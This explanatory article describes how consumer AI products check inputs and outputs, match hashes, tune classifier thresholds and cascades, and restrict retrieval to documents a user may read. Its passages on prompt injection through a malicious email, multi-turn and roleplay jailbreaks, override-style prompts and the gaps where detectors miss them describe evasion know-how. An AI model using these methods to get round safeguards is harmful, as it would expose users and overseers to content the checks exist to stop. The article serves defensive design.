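# How consumer AI products are built to keep content safe: input checks, access-controlled retrieval, output checks and complaints

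## What happens between a user's message and the answer?

A consumer AI product such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude consists of a model, which writes text or draws pictures, and other systems that control what reaches the model and what reaches the user. When a user sends a message, the product looks up stored information about the account, scores the message for signs of harm, fetches any documents or web pages the answer needs, runs the model and scores the model's output. This sequence is the request path. After the answer appears, some conversations go to human reviewers, some users complain, and the company keeps records.

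Social media companies mostly moderate other people's content. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, an account of research on 14 AI tools, points out that a message board checks the posts people upload, whereas an AI tool has to judge both the user's instructions and its own responses. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) adds that a chatbot is the other party to the conversation and usually serves one person at a time, so nobody else can report a bad answer unless the user shares it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (2025), Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, note that a US statute, Section 230, generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. They add that legal experts largely expect no similar protection for chatbots. AI companies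 are therefore more exposed, but they can stop or change the text before anyone reads it.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has connected her mailbox to an assistant and asks it to summarise this week's mail and tell her whether she can take ibuprofen with the new tablets her doctor mentions. Microsoft (2026) describes the order in which Copilot handles a request in a transparency note, and documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give more detail on steps that Microsoft covers only briefly.

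The product starts with the user's account. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day they use it and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult wrongly classed as under 18 gets an email and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Until they do, the product treats some subjects more cautiously, including violent or romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting. This probably wouldn't affect a question about painkillers, but it might affect one about fasting. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) states that users whose age is uncertain get the under-18 version by default.

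Next, an automated input check tests the message before the model answers. Copilot runs the new prompt, the conversation so far and the system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model) through several classifiers, which are programs that score how likely content is to fall into a given category. The earlier messages matter because a request that looks harmless alone can look worrying in context. Copilot also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse imagery, and other files for problems such as malicious code.

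Her message should pass. If she had written that she wanted to hurt herself, a classifier trained on the language of suicide and self-harm should have detected it, and Copilot would have ended the conversation and shown a crisis line. By contrast, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, that aims to have Claude respond with care in such conversations rather than refuse to engage.

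Once the message passes the input checks, Copilot's software determines whether the answer needs material from the web and which of several models should write it. Finding documents, messages or web pages and placing them in the model's input is called retrieval. For the mail summary, the assistant must search only her mailbox, using the permission she gave when she connected it. Microsoft describes the input classifiers as running before retrieval, so checking her message does not protect against a malicious email in her inbox. Such an email may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if the user had written it, and the product needs a separate defence against that.

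The model then writes its reply. Its training has shaped what it will help with, so it may answer in full, answer in part or decline. A good reply to the ibuprofen question would explain any known interaction with the drug named in the doctor's email and suggest that she confirm it with a pharmacist.

The output check then tests what the model has written. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, the model drafts several replies, each draft is checked against Google's policy guidelines, and the software ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the best. A product that displays words as the model produces them has to check the reply while the model is still writing it. When Copilot uses web pages, it shows links to them with the answer.

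Some conversations go on to human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the account. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban, and they can also complain about an answer that no classifier flagged. Microsoft's operations teams, for example, review the feedback users submit in Copilot. To judge a disputed block, reviewers need an audit log, which is a protected record of the text, the score and the version of the rules in force at the time.

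### Safeguards in the model and around it

The model's handling of the ibuprofen question came from training, while software around the model estimated the user's age, ran the classifiers and limited the mailbox search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, distinguishes model-level from system-level safeguards. OpenAI uses both to protect teenagers. It trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with anyone known or predicted to be under 18, and separate software limits sensitive content, suggests breaks and gives parents controls.

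OpenAI ran the card's main safety tests on the model without its system-level safeguards. It warns that the jailbreak scores, which measure how well the model resists prompts written to get round its training, cover only one layer of defence. The prompts are also deliberately hard. For both reasons, the scores do not show how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would see a failure.

Products use both levels because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Training allows finer judgement: a model can explain how a poison works and leave out how to make it, while a simple filter can only allow or block a text. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards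 to catch. Outside software can also use information that the model may not have, for example by comparing an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images (hash matching) or by spotting a pattern across many accounts. A company can also adjust a filter without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how the whole system handled prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The safeguards therefore stopped about 95% of the prompts that did not end in a harmless picture. That share was 99% for sexual content but 78% for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. These figures don't show how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures, because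 the prompts were adversarial and the automated grader that labeled the results may have made errors.

The two levels are also not fully separate. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the job, so a trick that fools the main model may also fool the classifier. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the main model's answer by automatically adding instructions to the system message.

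### From a written policy to an action

A usage policy is written in prose and has to be turned into narrower rules before software can apply it. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for developers who build on AI models, describes one way to do this. Foundry's filter sorts harmful content into four main categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and grades the severity in each as safe, low, medium or high. The developer then picks a threshold for each category, the level at which the filter starts to act. If the threshold is medium, the filter acts on content graded medium or high but not low.

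Under Microsoft's definitions of the levels, a sentence that describes bingeing and purging as a warning sign counts as safe, because medical and educational text does. A request for advice from someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide counts as low. In the sexual category, medical prescriptions and diagnoses also count as low. A developer who sets every threshold at low to be careful will therefore flag the bereaved person's request for help, and quite possibly a patient's question about sexual health.

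Once content has a severity level, the product can allow it, warn the user, limit what the product does, block the answer, or escalate the case to a person. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes warnings and blocked answers as the typical results of a flag in ChatGPT. The company may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and it reserves bans for egregious behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the choice of action depends on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, so the same message can lead to a warning on one account and a suspension on another.

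### Measuring a check

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them break the policy. A classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the product flags every message that scores above a threshold of 0.8. Of the 28 messages it flags, 18 break the policy and 10 are harmless.

- Recall is the share of violating messages that the check catches: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 10 of 980, or about 1%.
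- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really violate the policy: 18 of 28, or 64%.

More than a third of the flagged messages here were harmless, even with a false positive rate of 1%, and that proportion grows as violations get rarer. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.6, the same classifier might catch 19 of the 20 violations but flag 40 harmless messages. Google tells developers to adjust the threshold to find a balance, and to examine the cases where a filter blocks too much. Those mistakes are not evenly distributed. When Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, first launched, it gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups.

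Running a good classifier on everything takes a lot of computing, so some products use a cascade, in which a light check runs on all traffic and a more intensive check runs only on what the first one flags. In the example, the first check might flag 60 of the 1,000 messages, and the second would read only those 60. Because a flag from the first check only sends a message on for a second look and doesn't refuse it, designers can set that check to flag messages readily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a cascade, combined with updated models and other engineering improvements, cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness.

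### What "built in" means

A company can have an accurate classifier without building it into its product. A safeguard is built in when it passes four tests.

1. **Every route to the model passes the check.** Typed text is one route; voice, uploads, retrieved pages and earlier messages are others. On OpenAI's description, ChatGPT's image system does well here, because its monitor examines all text and images supplied to the generator and then the finished picture.

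2. **A flag leads to an action.** The action may be slight, such as an added instruction to the model, or it may come later, when a reviewer opens the case. A score that goes into a database and changes nothing is only a measurement.

3. **The product has a designed response for when it blocks something.** Google warns developers that a filter can leave the user with no output at all, and observes that most popular chatbots fall back on a canned apology. Copilot's crisis line is a more considered response. The response can also vary by route. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task that Astra is carrying out, users of ChatGPT may get to review the action and continue, whereas for developers using the programming interface the task stops.

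4. **Someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards.** That takes a record of the content, the classifier and its version, the score, the threshold and the action, along with any later change by a reviewer. OpenAI says it may give users the details and reasons for an enforcement decision, and that it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. Its staff can do neither reliably without such a record.

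## How is a message checked before the model answers?

Input checks range from a list of forbidden words, which software can search in under a millisecond, to a reasoning model that rereads the company's policy for every message. The more expensive checks can take more of a message's meaning into account. Large products combine several kinds, partly to save money and partly because each kind makes different mistakes.

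### Blocklists

A blocklist holds words, phrases or web addresses that a product won't accept. Software checks whether each message contains any of them. A moderator can update the list at once because there is no model to train. Some lists use regular expressions, search patterns that match variations on a phrase. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, suggests blocking keywords and web addresses linked to child sexual abuse material. OpenAI itself uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the web.

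Word lists miss altered spellings and ignore context. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, discuss a hateful sentence containing "D3ath", which a search for "death" wouldn't find. Another of their examples, a warning that anyone who threatens to kill immigrants will go to jail, is harmless but contains words that would be on a list.

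A list also covers only what somebody has thought of. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built GuardChain, an experimental pipeline for detecting jailbreaks whose first stage is a set of regular expressions. That stage settled 18% of the messages by itself in a test with familiar kinds of attack, but it caught only one of 3,196 attacks from other collections.

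### Hash matching

Hash matching does a similar job for uploaded pictures and videos. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies use perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. A typical method shrinks the picture to a coarse grid, turns the pattern of light and dark into a string of bits, and counts how many bits differ from each fingerprint on a list. If only a few differ, the software reports a match. Resized or compressed copies usually still match.

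A company needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and some suppliers offer only one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are matching technologies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child abuse material in the United States, supplies hash lists, including one for AI-generated material. Adding hashes to the list updates the check.

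Chatbots need this check because some users upload child sexual abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools. When it finds such material, it prevents the model from complying, reports the case to NCMEC and bans the account.

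Hash matching finds only images that have already been catalogued, so it misses newly generated ones. OpenAI therefore also runs uploads through Thorn's classifier, which estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. That estimate is weaker evidence than a match with an image an expert has already examined. Google's comparable tool assigns each image a priority for human review. Developers struggle to test these defences thoroughly because US law forbids them to possess or create such material, even for testing.

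### Small text classifiers

The cheapest text classifiers count words. A common method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a message and the rarer it is elsewhere. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, turns the weights into a score between 0 and 1. Majhi and colleagues trained several of these classifiers on roughly 30,000 prompts and compared them with language models. The new attacks in the table come from collections they kept out of the training data, and the costs are estimates based on cloud prices.

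| Classifier | Time per message | Cost per million messages | Recall, familiar attacks | Recall, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, a linear model on word counts | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM, decision trees on word counts | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, a small language model | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| WildGuard-7B, a larger language model used as downloaded | 418 ms | $140.78 | 80.3% | 82.7% |

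The word counters detect familiar attacks nearly as well as Gemma with a fraction of the compute, but they miss almost three quarters of new ones. The pipeline's word-count stage scored 72% of the new attacks as clearly harmless because the words that would have identified them had never appeared in its training data.

Gemma also did better on attacks like those it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when perfect, was 0.795 on the new attacks and 0.997 when the training data included prompts from the same collections. A product that relies on a trained classifier therefore has to keep retraining it as attacks change. The paper's results on disguised spelling conflict, with an F1 score for LightGBM of 0.948 in the main comparison and about 0.35 in an appendix, so I wouldn't count them as evidence either way.

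### Language models with fixed categories

A company can make a classifier by training a language model to score each message on a set list of categories. The model has already learned how words relate from a large amount of text, which helps it with unfamiliar wording.

To build the first version of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores content sent by developers, Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight separate outputs, one for each category. Training examples were hard to find. Only about four in 10,000 sampled prompts (0.04%) involved self-harm.

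One team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help select the next training examples. The classifier scored a large random sample of real traffic, and people then labelled a small selection of those messages. The selection included messages with high scores, messages with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, and messages drawn at random. In a trial, about 40% of the messages selected this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen purely at random. The team then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

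The classifier also learned biases from its training data. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team reduced this bias, but didn't remove it, by writing template sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English.

The current endpoint accepts text and images. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, it returns one overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Only six categories cover images: sexual content, two kinds of violence and three kinds of self-harm. The categories for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors cover only text, and OpenAI tells developers that the endpoint is no substitute for dedicated child-safety tools. ChatGPT runs an internal version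 of the endpoint on prompts and uploads.

Accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) summarises precision across all levels of recall in one figure, where 1 is again perfect. On public text samples, the figure was 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, so a developer whose product acts at a score of 0.8 may need a different threshold after an upgrade.

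Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that companies can download and run themselves. The original, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, introduced, reads four things:

- a list of categories with descriptions
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation
- the required format for the answer

Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score. Meta's staff labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses to train and test the classifier. Only 89 of the prompts fell under suicide and self-harm.

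During training, the researchers sometimes deleted a violated category from the list in the model's instructions and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model learned to apply only the listed categories, so a developer can remove one or describe a new one without retraining it. However, its training examples covered only the original categories.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 12B classifier covers 14 categories of harmful content and accepts several images at once. In Meta's tests on models' answers, it caught 69% of violations in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers. In seven other languages, it caught only 43% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers. Meta warns that judging some categories, such as defamation and false election information, may require up-to-date facts that the classifier lacks.

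A message that fits none of the categories passes the check. When Majhi and colleagues ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 on their collection of jailbreak prompts, it caught none of them. Many of those prompts only tell the model to ignore its instructions or play a part, which none of Meta's categories cover. Meta makes a separate classifier, Prompt Guard, to detect such prompts. An early version caught 99% of the familiar attacks but also flagged about 95% of the harmless prompts, so it was hardly usable in that setting.

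### Models that read the policy

Suppose a company decides that its assistant may discuss fasting with adults but may not give teenagers calorie targets. If a policy-reading model checks the messages, staff can make the change by editing a paragraph of the written policy. A conventional classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, so staff would have to collect and label examples under the new rule and train it again.

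OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a downloadable model of this kind. The model takes in a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Developers can supply any policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) presents a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

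OpenAI's internal equivalent is Safety Reasoner. The company trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts, so that it would learn to apply a policy rather than memorise one set of answers. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. Changing a policy is faster than retraining a classifier.

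This flexibility takes more time and computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers designed for high recall. Safety Reasoner then checks only the content they flag, so it can't catch anything they miss.

A model that reads the policy isn't always the most accurate classifier either. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a strict test in which a model had to classify each text under several policies at once, and one mistake under any policy made the whole answer wrong. Safety Reasoner classified 52.2% of texts correctly and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning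 can also misstate the policy, so a reviewer should check it against the text of the rule.

A trained classifier is probably the better choice for a stable, common category. Models that read a written policy are most useful when the rules are new, the examples are few or the cases are subtle.

### The uncertainty margin

A cascade needs a rule for deciding which messages to send to the more compute-intensive check. One option is to send only those that score close to the threshold. With a threshold *t* and a margin *d*, the first check allows any message that scores below *t* − *d*, blocks any that scores above *t* + *d*, and sends the rest to the next check.

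GuardChain normally uses a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, so messages that LightGBM scores from 0.35 to 0.65 go on to Mamba, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor. On the test with familiar attacks, only 1.9% of messages reached Mamba. The pipeline took 33 milliseconds on average, compared with 49 for LightGBM alone, but its F1 score was lower (0.911 compared with 0.968). One possible cause is that the regular expressions run first and no later stage can reverse their decisions.

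The same margin can behave very differently with another threshold. For toxic comments, Majhi and colleagues found that LightGBM worked best with a threshold of 0.15:

- With a margin of 0.05, scores from 0.10 to 0.20 go to the next stage. The average time was 58.6 milliseconds.
- With a margin of 0.15, everything from 0 to 0.30 goes on. The average time was 74.5 milliseconds.

In the second case the lower limit is zero, so no score is low enough for the first check to let a message through. Most comments are harmless and score near zero, so 99.5% of all comments went to the second stage. The average time is close to the sum of LightGBM's 49 milliseconds and Mamba's 24 because nearly every message went through both. F1 improved from 0.773 to 0.797, but the first check saved almost no computation.

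A margin doesn't help with messages that the first check gets badly wrong. Of the 3,196 new attacks, the first two stages caught 889 and Mamba caught another 397. The other 1,910 got through, most of them because LightGBM had scored them well below the margin. When run alone, Mamba caught 97.5% of these attacks. That figure may be too high, because the paper used the same trained version in every test and doesn't report keeping the new collections out of the training data. Mamba also wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test.

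Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 helped a little with new attacks, raising the pipeline's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. A product could also send a random share of low-scoring messages to the second stage. Markov and colleagues use a similar random draw for training data, which can turn up violations that the classifier scored as safe.

### Conversations, pictures and sound

A single message often doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is harmful. "How much would it take?" could be about paint or pills, and a threat may be a line from a short story. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent.

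Majhi and colleagues tested this with 500 artificial conversations of five messages each, which opened with an academic question, grew more specific and ended with an openly harmful request. In 71% of the conversations, the word-count SVM, which judged each message separately, flagged nothing before the last message, so an attacker who stopped one message earlier would have escaped it. LightGBM usually flagged the second message, but the researchers built all the conversations from templates and suspect that it was detecting the stock phrases.

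Llama Guard can take a whole conversation as input, which lets it classify the pills question in light of the earlier messages. Each check takes more compute as the conversation grows, because it has to process those messages again. OpenAI also uses context-aware classifiers, because some users have tried to draw ChatGPT into a fictional roleplay and uploaded abuse images as part of the story.

Pictures and words can also change each other's meaning. A request to make something "look real" is harmless with a drawing of a house but suspicious with a picture of a passport, so a check that scores text and pictures separately may miss the problem. Llama Guard 4 checks the two together. About a quarter of its training data included images, and most of the examples with several images had two to five. In tests on answers, it flagged 61% of the unsafe answers to prompts with several images, but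 only 41% of those to prompts with one.

OpenAI reports using classifiers that assess audio in real time. Its public moderation endpoint doesn't accept audio, so a developer who relies on it for a voice assistant has to transcribe the speech first, which removes the speaker's tone.

### Checking first or checking alongside

If the product finishes its check before the model starts, the user waits for both. Few people would notice a classifier that takes 50 milliseconds. A reasoning model can take much longer to check a message, so a product may run the check while the main model is writing. The user waits only for the slower of the two, but the company pays for some answers it discards.

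Running the check and the model at the same time is safe only if the product holds back the answer, and any action such as sending an email, until the check is finished. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores in the same call as an answer, but the scores don't stop the model from generating one. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, when the user may already have read it. To stop a request before generation, a developer has to call the moderation endpoint separately and wait for the result. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background to keep ChatGPT responsive, and can still step in if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

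Blocking a message before the model answers means judging it without knowing how the model would have replied. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs did, but it also increased refusals more. Presumably, the model would have answered some of the blocked requests safely.

### When the check itself fails

Classifiers sometimes time out or crash. A product fails closed if it then blocks the message, and fails open if it lets the message through unchecked. If a product fails closed, users can't get answers while the classifier is down. If it fails open, an attacker who finds a way to crash the classifier can get messages through unchecked.

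When OpenAI's moderation step can't finish, the response can contain an error instead of scores. The company's sample code checks for that error and stops, so it fails closed. A developer whose code checks only for a positive flag could easily miss the error and accidentally build a product that fails open.

A product can decide separately for each check whether to proceed when that check is unavailable. Refusing to answer a question about ibuprofen because a hate-speech classifier is down would protect nobody. But if hash matching is unavailable when a user uploads an image, the product can ask them to try again later, because a delay does little harm compared with processing an abuse image.

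If a developer sends OpenAI's moderation endpoint a picture without text, it returns a score of 0, rather than an error, for every category that doesn't support images. Hate is one of these categories, so the product will treat a hateful meme as clean unless the developer's code records which categories apply to images.

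## How does a product keep retrieved content within what the user may see?

A product that looks things up for its users has to check whether the user may see the content, as well as whether it is safe. For example, a bank's letter to a customer contains nothing harmful, so it would pass any safety check, but nobody except that customer should see it.

Most such products use embedding search, which finds text by meaning rather than by exact words. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, describes the usual steps. Software splits documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the database returns the passages with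 the closest vectors, often 10 or fewer. The software then sends those passages to the language model along with the question. This way, a question about a burst pipe can bring up an insurance clause on "escape of water", although the two share no words. But closeness measures only relevance, and *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the user may read the passage.

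### An instruction is not an access control

Suppose an insurer keeps every customer's letters in one database, and the system message tells its chatbot never to reveal one customer's letters to another. If a search places another customer's letter in the model's input, only the model's training keeps it from the user. That training sometimes fails, as GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak results showed, and an insurer can't accept even occasional leaks.

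A user can also request the neighbour's letter indirectly, by asking for a translation or asking whether anyone on their street has claimed for flooding. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cover attacks that make a system recite its stored documents and others that extract the contents without an obvious jailbreak. They conclude that neither a well-aligned model nor a prompt-injection detector is enough to prevent this, and that the retrieval path needs controls of its own. An output check won't reliably help, because a summary of the neighbour's letter looks much like a summary of the user's own.

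If the search never returns a document, the model can't reveal it, however the user words the question, unless the company also trained the model on it. Filtering at the search stage also helps against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out only whether a certain record exists. A chatbot that replies "I found three documents, but you can't open them" has revealed that those documents exist. Passages the user may not read should not affect the answer or the number of results it mentions.

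### Who may read what

The simplest case is content that only one user may see, such as a connected mailbox or an assistant's memories of that user's past chats. The product can store each account's passages separately, or tag every passage with an account number and search only those tagged with the user's number.

A connected drive is harder to handle because it includes files that other people own and can stop sharing at any time. Each file has an access-control list of the users or groups that may read it. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) explains that these lists become difficult to maintain when there are many users, so organisations often give permissions to roles and then assign roles to people. A person may read whatever any of their roles may read. A family account with "parent" and "child" roles could work the same way.

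Sharing a page by link lets anyone who has the address read it, but doesn't make the page public. A product that adds such pages to a general search index gives access to people who don't have the address, without asking the owner.

Every customer using a service assistant may read the help pages, but each may read only their own orders and bills. The product often doesn't need embedding search to retrieve those records. It can answer "Where is my parcel?" with an ordinary database query that selects the logged-in customer's orders.

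### Filtering after, during or before the search

Filtering after the search is the easiest method to add to an existing product. The software searches the whole collection, then removes what the user may not read before passing the rest to the model. *SIEVE* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get *k* results when a user may read a share *s* of the collection. The software fetches *k*/*s* candidates and filters them. If fewer than *k* remain, it searches again for 2*k*/*s*.

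Filtering during the search depends on how the index works. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to others near it. A search starts at one vector and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question's vector, so it examines only a small part of the collection. One way to filter is to let the search pass through any vector but return only those the user may see. This produces *k* results in a single pass, but the search slows down as the share of permitted vectors shrinks.

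Another way is for the search to move only through permitted vectors. If few vectors are permitted, they may split into groups with no links between them, and the search can stop before it reaches the best match. An index called ACORN reduces this risk by also considering the neighbours of neighbours.

The product can instead build a separate index in advance for each user or role, containing only what they may read. Searches are then fast and need no filter, but a passage that 50 roles may read must be stored 50 times.

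If a user may read only a few thousand passages, the software can skip the index and compare the question with every one of them, which always finds the closest matches. Search is harder when there are too many permitted passages to compare one by one but too few for a filtered search to be efficient. Li and colleagues call this range the "unhappy middle".

### The inflation factor

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure the wasted effort with an inflation factor, λ. They define it for a role, but it works equally well for a single user:

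λ = (vectors in the index) ÷ (vectors in the index that the user may read), rounded up

If the user may read everything, λ is 1. If they may read 300,000 of a million passages, the ratio is 3.33 and λ is 4.

If a user may read 10,000 of a million passages, or 1%, the inflation factor is 100. A search for the top 10 must then examine about 10 × 100 = 1,000 candidates and discard about 990.

If each candidate passage has a 1% chance of being one the user may read, a search needs 1,000 candidates on average to find 10 permitted passages. About 46% of searches will find fewer than 10 among the first 1,000. Doubling the number of candidates, as in the retry that Li and colleagues describe, reduces that share to about 0.5%.

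An HNSW search needs more candidates still. To find the top 10 accurately, it typically keeps a working list of 50 to 100, and an inflation factor of 100 turns that into 5,000 to 10,000. On their own machine, Han and colleagues fitted a formula for the search time, where *n* is the number of vectors in the index and *e* is the length of the working list:

time = 0.0821 log₂ *n* + 0.1159 *e* + 2.311

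This comes to about 15 units for a separate index of 10,000 vectors and a list of 100. For the shared index of a million vectors and a list of 10,000, it comes to about 1,163 units, or 78 times as long. The longer list accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Relevance and permission are often related, though all of this assumes they aren't. When a woman asks about her prescription, her own doctor's letters are probably among the closest passages, so the search may need far fewer than 1,000 candidates. But suppose a parent searches a school association's shared drive for a complaint about a teacher, and every relevant passage is in a committee folder that the parent can't open. The nearest 1,000 candidates may then include none the parent is allowed to see. The product should be able to return fewer than ten passages in that case, because going further down the list would only add irrelevant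 ones.

Li and colleagues' system, SIEVE, allows for this in its estimates. In Han and colleagues' presentation of the formula, the work a search takes grows with the ratio of all vectors to permitted ones, raised to a power that reflects how relevance and permission are related for that question. In the example above, a power of 1 gives the full factor of 100, while a power of 0.5 gives a factor of only 10.

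### What extra storage buys

Many designs fall between one shared index and a separate index for every user. HoneyBee groups roles into overlapping indexes within a storage limit. Zhong and colleagues tested it on a million Wikipedia passages with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index, and one per combination of roles took up to 408 times. When permissions followed a hierarchy like a company's departments and offices, HoneyBee was up to 6 times as fast as filtering after the search and used 1.4 times the storage of a shared index. With random permissions, it was 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage, because there were no natural groups to separate.

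SIEVE uses past searches to identify filters that come up often and that the shared index handles slowly. It builds extra indexes for those filters and keeps the shared index for everything else. An index built for two groups can also serve searches limited to one of them. Li and colleagues report searches up to 8.06 times as fast as with other indexes, using less than 2.15 times the memory of a standard HNSW index.

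VEDA, the design by Han and colleagues, sorts passages into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them. It can then copy a block into another group, which takes storage but doesn't expose any role to passages it may not read. It can also merge two blocks without using extra storage, but some roles are then allowed to read only some of the passages in the merged block. VEDA makes the changes that save the most search time for the storage they use.

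When a user searches, VEDA starts with the indexes that contain only passages the user may see. It then searches deeper into an index that mixes permitted and forbidden passages only if that index could still hold a passage closer to the query than the tenth-best result so far. In most cases, the deeper search wasn't needed.

Han and colleagues compared the designs on a million image vectors with 82 simulated roles. Recall here means the share of the ten closest permitted items that a search finds. The speeds are for questions that resemble the user's permitted data, and the recall figures are for questions that don't.

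| Design | Target storage | Searches per second | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 1× | 24 | 90–93% |
| HoneyBee | 1.1× | 163 | 90–93% |
| SIEVE | 1.1× | 865 | at least 99% |
| ACORN-γ, with extra links in the index | 1.1× | 1,290 | 94–97% |
| ACORN-1, with a standard index | 1.1× | 2,118 | below 40% |
| VEDA | 1.1× | 2,024 | at least 99% |
| One index per role | 11.4× | 5,766 | at least 99% |

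ACORN-1 is slightly faster than VEDA but misses most of the right results. VEDA's lead depends on users being allowed to read only a small part of the collection. In a test where each user held several roles and could often read much more, VEDA ran 2,065 searches a second and ACORN-γ ran 3,056. Han and colleagues themselves send a search to the shared index when the user may read more than 80% of the data.

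I expect the storage problem to be smaller for a consumer assistant than these tests suggest. They simulate organisations, where many roles share the same documents. Hardly anyone shares a mailbox or a chat history, so a separate index for each account duplicates almost nothing. Speed may matter less too. Even at 24 searches a second, one search takes about 41 milliseconds, which few users would notice while waiting for a written answer, although the computing costs would be significant over millions of users. Poor recall does more damage, because the assistant may tell someone that a letter doesn't exist when it's in their drive.

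### When permissions change

Permissions are fairly easy to enforce if they never change. Lea Kissner, a co-author of Google's paper on its permission system, Zanzibar, gives the example of an email that only its recipient may read. In a passage quoted by AuthZed, a company that sells permission software, Kissner says enforcement gets difficult once people can update the access-control list.

A search index usually holds its own copy of the permissions, and that copy can be out of date. If Ana removes her former partner Ben from a shared folder at nine o'clock and the index refreshes at ten, Ben's assistant can quote from its files for an hour after he loses access.

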